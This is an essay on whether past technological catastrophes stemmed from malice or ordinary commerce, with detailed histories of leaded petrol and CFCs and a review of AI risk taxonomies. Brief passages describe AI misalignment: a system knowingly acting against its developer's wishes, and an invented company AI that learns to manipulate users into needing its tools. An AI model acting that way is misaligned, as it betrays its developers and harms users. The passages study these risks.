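# Malicious Actors and Ordinary Commerce as Sources of Technological Catastrophe

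## How past harms are sorted by who caused them and why

Technology has caused mass harm in two broad ways. Businesses have hurt people as a side effect of ordinary trade, as the makers of leaded petrol did. People and governments have also used technology to do harm deliberately, as armies did with mustard gas. Governments, companies and donors who want to prevent a disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) have to divide their money between stopping attackers and limiting the harm that ordinary sales of AI products could cause. If commerce caused most past technological catastrophes, that is a reason to spend more on the commercial side, though not a conclusive one. Comparing the two sources of harm requires defined terms and a rule for classifying events.

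### Terms

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. An insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the crash record of drivers of that age. The same driver also belongs to the classes of van drivers and Naples residents, and each class gives a different estimate. Anyone who compiles a list of technological catastrophes must also choose a reference class. Limiting the list to events that killed people on a single day leaves out pollution that kills over decades, which lowers the share of harm attributed to business.

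The working threshold for a catastrophe is at least 1,000 deaths, injury on a comparable scale, or losses of 10 billion dollars, whether the harm comes in one night or over fifty years. These figures are a convenience, and others would choose differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind leave the exact threshold for "severe harm" from AI open, because they think society should set it. They do exclude any harm that happens regularly, so a fatal crash by a self-driving car would not qualify, since human drivers kill people every day. That makes sense for their purpose, because society can watch a regular harm and correct it, while it may get only one chance with a sudden disaster. But much commercial harm is regular, and a definition built on single incidents would exclude it.

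A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, how, and where someone could stop it. The practice is common in cybersecurity. Shah and colleagues use it to describe likely attackers, their motives, what an AI system would add to their abilities, and how much damage they could do. The method also applies to harms that involve no attacker. A threat model for a pesticide would identify the manufacturer, trace the chemical from the field to the river to the drinking water, and identify the points where a test, a ban or a filter would prevent the harm.

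An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to a sale. A dry cleaner who lets solvent drain into the soil saves money for himself and his customers, while a neighbour with a well bears the cost. Companies can easily overlook such costs when they assess their own risks. US companies must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 recorded incidents in which AI systems did harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to cost the company itself something, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so this is indirect evidence, though it fits what the theory of externalities predicts.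 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls this moral hazard, meaning that the people best placed to prevent a harm have little reason to do so because somebody else bears it.

### The ladder of intent

Criminal lawyers have long graded people by their state of mind when they caused harm. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, defines four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Most US states use this classification, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's website. Below these four is liability without fault, which the Code allows mainly for minor offences.

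| Rung | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants the harm, for its own sake or as a step towards something else | He pushes the wall onto the greenhouse to get even with his neighbour |
| Knowledge | He does not want the harm but is practically certain it will follow | He wants the wall gone, sees that it can only fall on the greenhouse, and pushes |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | He thinks it may well fall that way, and skips the props because they would cost him a day |
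| Negligence | He fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | He never looks at which way the wall leans |
| No fault | He takes proper care and the harm happens anyway | He props the wall, and an old drain that no survey showed gives way beneath it |

The glass breaks in every row. In the second and third rows, the man breaks it because he is saving himself trouble or money, and much of the argument about corporate harm concerns people in those two rows.

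The Code also counts a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes otherwise, so a manager cannot avoid being treated as knowing it simply by declining to read a report. "Person" can include a corporation, but it is harder to decide whose state of mind counts as the corporation's, since a chemist may know something that the board does not.

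One event can also involve two levels of culpability. LawShelf, an online law course, gives the example of a woman who blows up an airliner to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

### The sorting rule

The rule for sorting past harms draws one line, between purpose and knowledge. If harm is the aim, or the means to the aim, the event counts as deliberate misuse and the person responsible as a malicious actor. If harm is a by-product of seeking profit, the event counts as ordinary commerce, even when the firm knew about the harm, hid it or broke the law. All hundred deaths on the airliner count as deliberate misuse because the plan was to kill.

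A useful test is whether the plan would still work if nobody got hurt. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom collects money only because the hospital suffers, whereas a manufacturer of poisonous paint would sell at least as many tins if the paint were harmless.

The rule classifies events rather than products. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for demolition and tunnelling, and *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, recounts how quickly other uses followed. The Prussian army used it against French fortifications in 1870, and assassins began using it in the same decade. Under the rule, a quarryman's death from a badly timed charge counts as a harm of commerce, while an anarchist's killing of a minister with dynamite from the same crate counts as misuse.

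The rule sorts harms by cause and does not measure blame, so it puts a seller who knowingly poisons people in the same category as a shopkeeper who harms them by accident. This can look like an acquittal of the knowing seller, especially since the Model Penal Code treats purpose and knowledge as nearly equal in culpability, and recklessness is enough for guilt where a statute does not specify a state of mind. The rule separates both sellers from deliberate attackers because the remedies differ. A firm that harms people as a by-product will usually change its ways once the harm costs more than it earns, or once a regulator removes the product from sale. An attacker who is stopped by one obstacle will look for another way to do the same harm. Shah and colleagues group AI risks by which party has bad intent for much the same reason, since defences against a hostile person have to withstand his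 attempts to get round them.

Other classifications define intentional harm differently, which changes the totals. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and coded a risk as intentional when the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. They coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. Their definition groups people who foresee harm with people who seek it, so a firm that knew its product was toxic falls in the same category as a poisoner. An unknown share of the risks coded as intentional would be classified differently under the rule above.

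### Accident and misuse

Much writing on AI risk has used a coarser scheme with only two categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the division into accidents and misuse the prevailing approach, and versions of it survive. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on how to trace AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) to the people who run them, divides the harm that agents do by whether the operator is benign or malicious. In one of its examples, a benign operator has misconfigured a price-monitoring agent, which sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everybody else. The division covers this careless operator but has no category for one who reads the complaints, works out what it would cost to slow the agent down, and leaves it running.

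Adding categories does not necessarily close the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the three overlap and do not cover everything. Shah and colleagues use four areas. In misuse, a user turns the system to harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against those wishes. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause, and structural risks are harms that no single party could have prevented by behaving differently. These areas leave out a company that knows its product is hurting some of its customers and keeps selling it. The customers are not attacking anyone, the system does what the developer built it to do, and the company is not mistaken about the consequences. The harm is hardly structural either, since the company could end it with one decision. Shah and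 colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and the omission is reasonable in a paper mostly about hostile users and hostile systems, but it would seriously weaken a count of past catastrophes.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to sorting existential risks (human extinction or something about as bad) into accidents and misuse. Krueger argued that the word "accident" absolves the people who built and released the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger instead expected the danger to come from fairly selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves, and treated reckless and negligent deployment as the default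 for any technology that can impose big externalities, unless regulation prevents it.

Most of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth wrote that he associates it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later the lead author on the DeepMind paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or firm was at fault. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned a good deal of blame. Some replies supported Krueger. Olivier Coutu reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it sounds to them like a child's excuse for a broken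 vase. Rob Bensinger worried that researchers who hear an alternative such as "recklessness risk" will check their own feelings, find nothing reckless, and conclude that the warning is for someone else.

Krueger's critics were mostly right about the word "accident", since in ordinary English an accident can be someone's fault. But Krueger mainly objected to pairing "accident" with "misuse", and that objection holds up better. When Bensinger defended a plain division between outcomes that developers intend and outcomes that they don't, Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome or merely that they could have predicted it. "Accident or misuse" doesn't distinguish between purpose and knowledge in this way. Byrnes still wanted some way to tell newcomers that an AI could kill people against its makers' wishes, since many newcomers assume that a catastrophe requires someone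 malicious. But he agreed that the two words make a poor dichotomy, and gave the example of two countries at war whose AI systems each do what their generals want and together kill everyone.

So a person can be to blame for an accident, but a single label for all harm caused without malice groups the man who knew where the wall would fall with the man who could not have known about the drain. A better survey would have helped the second man, while the first needed a reason to care about the greenhouse.

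### Structure and accountability

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the terms "misuse" and "accident" for a different reason. They argued that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, when the causes often lie further back. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. More skilful engineers might have helped, but anyone in those jobs would have felt the same pressure.

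The structural perspective asks how a technology changes the incentives around it, and how existing incentives shape what people do with the technology. On one account of the origins of the First World War, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to spread a war that few of them wanted. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set off the slide.

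*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a third category beside commerce and misuse. The Uber crash has both a structural cause and some bad judgement in it, so a question like "what share of the risk is structural?" has no good answer. If that is right, competition among petrol companies or armies is something to look for inside each entry in the record, and it does not settle whether the entry belongs under commerce or misuse.

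*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large harms from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. This produces six categories. In the first, no single institution is responsible, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. Two others cover miscalculation, one where a technology has a bigger effect than its makers expected and one where it has a worse effect. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states, which are kept separate because a wealthy state can build technology that a criminal would have to steal.

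Wilful indifference falls between the miscalculations and the weapons. Critch and Russell illustrate it with an invented company whose automated testing system learns to win users by making them cause one another problems that only the company's tools can fix. Some employees object, but there is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing conclusive because nobody can interpret the system, and the company keeps growing. No one in the story wants to hurt the users, but the company accepts the harm as a side effect, so under the sorting rule above it is ordinary commerce. Critch and Russell also say that indifference makes the miscalculations more likely, so it is partly a cause of the other categories and partly a category of its own. Still, it covers sellers who know their products cause harm, and the three questions are not limited to AI.

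### Cases that strain the rule

Five sorts of case are hard to place.

- A firm that conceals a known danger is seeking profit, but it deceives its customers on purpose, and the deception keeps them exposed.
- After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, and if that were true the deaths would change columns.
- A drug trafficker sells to willing buyers for profit, as a shopkeeper does, in a trade that the law forbids altogether.
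- When a state buys weapons from a private manufacturer and uses them, the manufacturer's motive is commercial and the state's is not.
- A state-run plant that fails, as Chernobyl did in 1986, involves neither a profit-seeking owner nor anyone who wished for harm.

### Units of harm

Even with every event in its column, the harms cannot simply be added up, because people record them in different units. Deaths are the simplest unit. After an explosion, someone can count the bodies, or at least the missing people. But nobody can identify the particular people a pollutant killed, so epidemiologists estimate how many more people died than would have died without it, and the estimate depends on their model.

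Counting deaths also gives the same weight to the death of an infant and that of a ninety-year-old, and it leaves out everyone who survives in poor health. Health economists therefore count years of healthy life lost. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people live with an illness, weighting each year of illness from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A woman who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses 40 years, and a man who lives for 20 years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses 4.

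Some harms barely register in either unit. Lead can lower the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, though very few of them will die of it or ever receive a diagnosis. Financial disasters are measured in money, but the loss at the worst moment can be very different from the loss that lasts. The fall in prices during the flash crash was a hundred times the 10-billion-dollar threshold, but most of the value came back the same day.

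Suppose an explosion kills 2,000 people and a pollutant lowers the IQ of a million children by two points each. Which harm counts as worse depends on the dollar values assigned to deaths and IQ points. When US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, they value preventing one death at somewhat more than 10 million dollars. At 10 million, the explosion's cost is 20 billion dollars. Economists usually price an IQ point by the lifetime earnings a person loses. At an illustrative 10,000 dollars a point, the pollutant's cost is also 20 billion, and at 20,000 it is twice the explosion's. The usual methods tie the value of a life to income, so an analyst might value each death at 1 million dollars if the explosion happened in a poor country. The explosion's cost would then be 2 billion, far below the pollutant's, although the same number of people died.

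The working threshold treats 1,000 deaths as equivalent to 10 billion dollars in losses, which values each death at 10 million dollars, wherever it happens. A different value would change which financial losses qualify for the list, and therefore the balance between the columns.

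## Leaded petrol and CFCs, products that did harm in normal use

Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans) did harm even though they worked as their makers intended and customers used them properly. Under the sorting rule, both belong to ordinary commerce. The harm built up too slowly for any one day's damage to have been news.

Leaded petrol and CFCs have similar histories. A manufacturer finds a cheap substance that solves a real problem. Each use releases only a little of it. An American car of the early 1970s that burned ten gallons a week, at about two grams of lead a gallon, used roughly a kilogram of lead a year, and its driver had no reason to notice. The substance lasts long enough to spread across a city or, in the case of CFCs, around the planet. The damage appears years later, often in people who never bought the product, which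 makes it an externality. The seller knows more about the substance than anyone else and often pays for the research on it.

Each step weakens a check that normally stops a bad product. People who fall ill after eating a tin of fish stop buying that brand, and a cluster of sick customers brings in a health inspector. But a child with lead in her blood can't tell which cars it came from, and neither can her doctor or a court. An inspector may also find that the seller holds most of the evidence.

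### Tetraethyl lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more power from each litre, but under high pressure some of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This causes a metallic knock, reduces power and can damage the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his co-workers at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stopped the knock. The company was trying to overtake Ford by selling bigger, faster cars, which needed high-compression engines. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. The next year General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it under a name that did not mention lead.

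Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, showed from officials' letters that the US government received warnings about leaded petrol before the first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A senior official there advised against an investigation because it might take a year, and proposed relying on the industry's data. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of DuPont, which made the additive, whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley answered that they had thought about it seriously but had done no experiments. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

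General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to study the exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, which it got. Bureau officials kept the word "lead" out of their letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

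In late October 1924, workers who handled the concentrated lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five of the 49 men died within the week, and 35 others had severe tremors, palsies and other signs of poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that the petrol posed no danger to the public. Reporters soon learned of more than 300 poisonings in two years at a DuPont plant, which its workers called the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, blamed careless workers. At a press conference he washed his hands in the additive to try to show that it was safe.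 The year before, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

### The Kehoe rule

The deaths proved that the concentrate could kill, but drivers burned it very dilute, and nobody had shown that exhaust hurt anyone. On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, trade unions and public health experts together in Washington to discuss the question. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales that month. Its spokesman Frank Howard called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give up a certain means of saving petroleum because some animals had died in experiments. Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on lead, replied that you could control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be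 using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, gave the industry its most effective argument. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would immediately stop distributing leaded petrol. Until then, he said, nobody should discard so valuable a product "on the basis of opinion". Under what historians call the Kehoe rule, a seller may treat a product as safe until its critics prove harm.

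The rule had some merit, since no experiment can prove that a substance will never harm anyone, and most of the public health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban a useful fuel on suspicion. A lead industry spokesman named Cole likewise complained in 1975 that opponents who wanted proof of safety never defined "proof". But *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, explained that the rule protected the company however the facts turned out. If leaded petrol was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proof would take decades, and until then the company would keep the profits while the public carried the risk. The promise to withdraw the product also had no legal force.

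The conference asked for an independent, publicly funded investigation, and a committee of seven university scientists and physicians carried it out. They examined 252 men in Ohio, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with workers in two dusty lead plants. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use. This finding reflected the study's limits rather than industry influence. The committee had spent seven months studying working men with at most a couple of years of exposure, but the worst effects would fall on small children and on the hearts of people in old age. Its members foresaw part of the problem. They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might in time cause chronic disease, and they urged the government to keep studying it at public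 expense.

The Public Health Service did not pay for research on leaded petrol. Kehoe, who was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, advised that the industry should pay instead, and it did so for the next forty years. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Tobacco companies later used doubt much as the lead industry had. Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926, and by the early 1970s American motorists were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

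### Patterson and the epidemiologists

Kehoe's experiments on volunteers seemed to show that the body excretes as much lead as it takes in. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and normal, and that it did harm only above a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for young children. The World Health Organization now advises doctors to find and remove the source of exposure at 5 micrograms per decilitre.

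The geochemist Clair Patterson disputed the use of the word "normal" for typical lead levels. He had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, and in doing so had learned how much lead contaminated everything around him. In 1965 he estimated that typical Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as their bodies would naturally contain. City air held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, over 2,000 times his estimate of the natural background, 0.0005. Kehoe had measured typical levels in a polluted country and mistaken them for natural ones. Patterson also told a Senate hearing in 1966 that health agencies should not decide such questions jointly with the companies that sold the lead.

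His figures showed that the exposure was unnatural, but not that it was doing damage. Evidence of damage came during the 1970s, when epidemiologists found that children with more lead in their bodies had lower IQs and more behavioural trouble, at levels well below those that made a child visibly ill. The industry replied that only very high doses did harm, that the body got rid of the rest, that children got their lead from old paint and not from petrol, and that lead poisoning was a disease of poverty (Hall, Land and colleagues, 2013, *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*). The argument about paint was the strongest, since poor children did live with more flaking paint, and better statistics could only partly answer it.

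In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol from 2 grams a gallon to 0.5 over five years, and in 1985 it cut the limit again, to almost nothing. It acted partly out of concern for children and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to clean their exhaust under the Clean Air Act. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995, closely tracking the yearly cuts. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80% to under 5%.

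The United States also banned lead in household paint and plumbing in those years, so petrol does not explain all of the fall. But blood lead fell with petrol lead in countries with different paint laws and plumbing too. An earlier review of 17 studies on five continents found a median correlation of 0.94 between lead in petrol and lead in blood. Angrand and colleagues added 38 more reports and again found blood lead falling nearly everywhere, though they recorded places where it did not follow petrol lead. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell for six years while the petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai the lead content of petrol halved but blood lead barely moved, probably because people bought twice as much petrol.

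Cities in the Soviet Union began removing lead from petrol in the late 1960s, and Japan and the United States followed, but the rest of the world took much longer. Sales moved towards poorer countries as the rich ones stopped. In 2010 Innospec, the successor to Octel, the main manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. A partnership led by the United Nations Environment Programme helped the remaining countries convert their refineries and fuel supplies. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that cars had by then put more than nine million tonnes of lead into the environment. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

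### Lost IQ in the United States

The most thorough attempt to add up the damage to American minds is by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used a national health survey that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. Much of the exposure took place before the survey data began, so they estimated children's blood lead for 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans bought each year, using the relationship between the two in later data. They then applied the results to census figures to estimate how many people alive in 2015 had been exposed to each level of lead as children.

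More than 170 million people, over half the population, had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as small children. The researchers estimated the total IQ loss by multiplying the number of people at each lead level by the average loss that earlier studies had found at that level, then adding the results. The total was 824,097,690 points, an average of 2.6 for each of the 318,479,402 people in the country. The average is 2.7 without the about 17 million people born before 1940, for whom the researchers made no estimate. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

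A loss of 2.6 IQ points would not be noticeable in one person, but it matters more across a population because a small shift in the average moves many people past any fixed cutoff. IQ tests have an average of 100, and about 2.3% of people score below 70, the usual boundary for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 2.6 points, about 3.4% would score below 70. At the previous section's illustrative price of 10,000 dollars a point, the total loss is worth more than 8 trillion dollars, over 800 times the working threshold for a catastrophe.

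The total is less certain than its precision suggests. For people born before the mid-1970s, who include the worst affected, it depends on a curve fitted to later years. It also counts all the lead in children's blood, including lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period. The calculation also assumes that lead causes the whole difference in IQ that earlier studies attributed to it. These problems could change the total substantially, but it would have to be several hundred times too high for the true figure to fall below the threshold.

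Lead's effect on crime is less certain. Several researchers noticed that American crime rose and fell about twenty years after lead exposure did, and by one estimate the removal of lead accounted for 56% of the fall in violent crime between 1992 and 2002. When other researchers followed individual children into adulthood, lead typically explained less than 1% of the variation in offending. Hall and colleagues concluded that lead may have had a small effect on crime rates, but probably not a large one. The larger estimates come from comparing whole states and countries, where many other things changed at the same time.

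### Deaths from lead worldwide

Lead also kills adults, mostly through heart disease and stroke. Estimates of the number of deaths have risen enormously in a few years, although exposure has not.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease study, for 2019 | 850,000 | Counts only deaths caused by higher blood pressure |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, for 2019 | 5.5 million | Counts all effects on the heart and arteries, from lead in blood |
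| Global Burden of Disease study, for 2021 | 1.5 million | Revised estimate, with a range from below zero to 3.1 million |
| Global Burden of Disease study, for 2023 | 3.5 million | Counts all effects on the heart and arteries, from estimated lead in bone |

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington produces the Global Burden of Disease estimates. Part of the disagreement over lead's death toll is about how lead kills. Everyone accepts that lead raises blood pressure, but it also hardens arteries in other ways. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, whose work the World Bank helped to fund, argued that the institute had missed most of the deaths by counting only those due to blood pressure. They applied the relationship between blood lead and heart deaths in American data to the whole world. *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure is even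 worse* (2023), a story by the American broadcaster NPR that the local station WYSO carried, reports that Michael Brauer, who led the institute's work on lead, questioned their total but welcomed the attention to adults.

The other part is how to measure exposure. Lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a blood test on a man of 60 is a poor measure of the lead he breathed from traffic at 20. Bone keeps it for years or decades. In a 2026 study of dementia, the University of Michigan School of Public Health reported a strong association with bone lead and none with current blood lead. The institute used bone lead for its newest estimate. Air Quality News reported in *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* that researchers followed more than 42,000 American adults and found that 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone was associated with a 16% higher risk of dying from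 heart disease, and 25 micrograms with a 41% higher risk. They estimated that average bone lead worldwide did not peak until about 2001. In June 2026 WHO adopted the institute's new figure in its fact sheet *Lead poisoning*, where it also said that no level of lead is known to be harmless.

All the large estimates share a weakness, because they compare people who happened to have more lead exposure with people who had less. People with more exposure tend to be poorer, and poverty also shortens lives. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 estimate ranged from about 176,000 deaths prevented to 3.1 million deaths caused. The lower end means that the data then in use could not rule out an effect of zero, not that anyone thinks lead is good for the heart.

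Accidents of history that exposed some people to lead and spared others offer a better test, but few exist. *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?*, from the Center for Global Development, found only two such studies of deaths. One used American stock-car races, whose organisers allowed leaded fuel until 2007, and found 37 extra heart deaths per 100,000 people near the tracks. The Center's paper estimated that the races had raised average blood lead by 0.1 micrograms. If deaths rise in proportion to blood lead, a level of 5 micrograms, roughly the average in poorer countries, would cause 1,850 extra deaths per 100,000 people, on top of a normal rate of 1,845. That would double the risk, whereas the estimate of 5.5 million deaths assumed that it rose by half. The race study therefore doesn't contradict the high figure, but it isn't strong confirmation either, because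 the calculation multiplies the effect of a tiny difference in blood lead by fifty.

On the current evidence, lead is more likely to kill a few million people a year than a few hundred thousand. But these figures cover lead from every source, including battery recycling, paint, cooking pots, water pipes and adulterated spices, and the researchers did not separate out petrol. They do think past use of leaded petrol explains much of the long-term burden. If it caused only a tenth of the 2023 deaths, it would still have killed 350,000 people that year.

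### CFCs and the ozone layer

Angrand and colleagues say that society "made the same error" with CFCs as with lead, by adopting a promising technology without heed to its consequences. Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs, in 1928, but the two products began differently. Home refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and this time Midgley demonstrated his product's safety honestly, in 1930, by breathing in a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later used the gases in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and for more than forty years no ordinary safety test would have found anything wrong. The makers of CFCs therefore began on the bottom rung of the ladder of intent, without fault, whereas the makers of leaded petrol were at least reckless from the start.

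The trouble came from the quality that made CFCs safe to breathe. They hardly react with anything, so nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over years they drift up into the stratosphere. There the ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out what would happen next. At that height strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

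- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from the ozone and then passes it to a free oxygen atom (O), forming ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine is unchanged and can repeat the process. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from this cycle. Molina and Rowland also calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

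The industry's first response resembled the one in 1925. The trade press quoted the chairman of DuPont, by then the largest maker of CFCs, as calling the theory a science fiction tale. DuPont also promised, in almost the same words as Kehoe, to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. The science was still uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2 to 4% in 1984, as chemists corrected their reaction rates. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries banned most CFC spray cans around 1980, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

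In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station fell by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted this. Researchers later found that chlorine reacts much faster on the surface of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 without waiting for the proof that the Kehoe rule would have required. Research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine at the time.

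The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve production of CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, and created a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. In 2018, air samples showed that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Scientists traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped.

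Most of the harm from CFCs therefore never happened, so researchers estimate its size with models of a "world avoided", in which nobody signed the treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA (2009) assumed that CFC production grew by 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. Other researchers estimated how much skin cancer the extra ultraviolet light would cause. Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) estimated that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 with no treaty and doubled under the 1987 version. With the 1992 amendments, they would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that the treaty would prevent 2 million cases a year by 2030. The EPA estimated in 2020 that Americans born between 1890 and 2100 would avoid 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths.

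The EPA's total is so much larger mainly because it covers two centuries of births, and most of its cases are skin cancers that rarely kill. Every figure also assumes that governments and companies would have kept increasing production as the ozone layer collapsed, which is hard to believe. They would probably have acted later and at greater cost, so the models overstate what the treaty itself prevented. The actual harm is much smaller, though Slaper's 10% peak is still ahead. The treaty's scientific panel reported in 2022 that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled substances. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Whether past catastrophes should include harm that people foresaw and prevented is a question for the tally.

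### Why CFCs ended sooner

The world stopped making CFCs for most uses 36 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. It took 99 years from Clark's letter to the end of leaded petrol.

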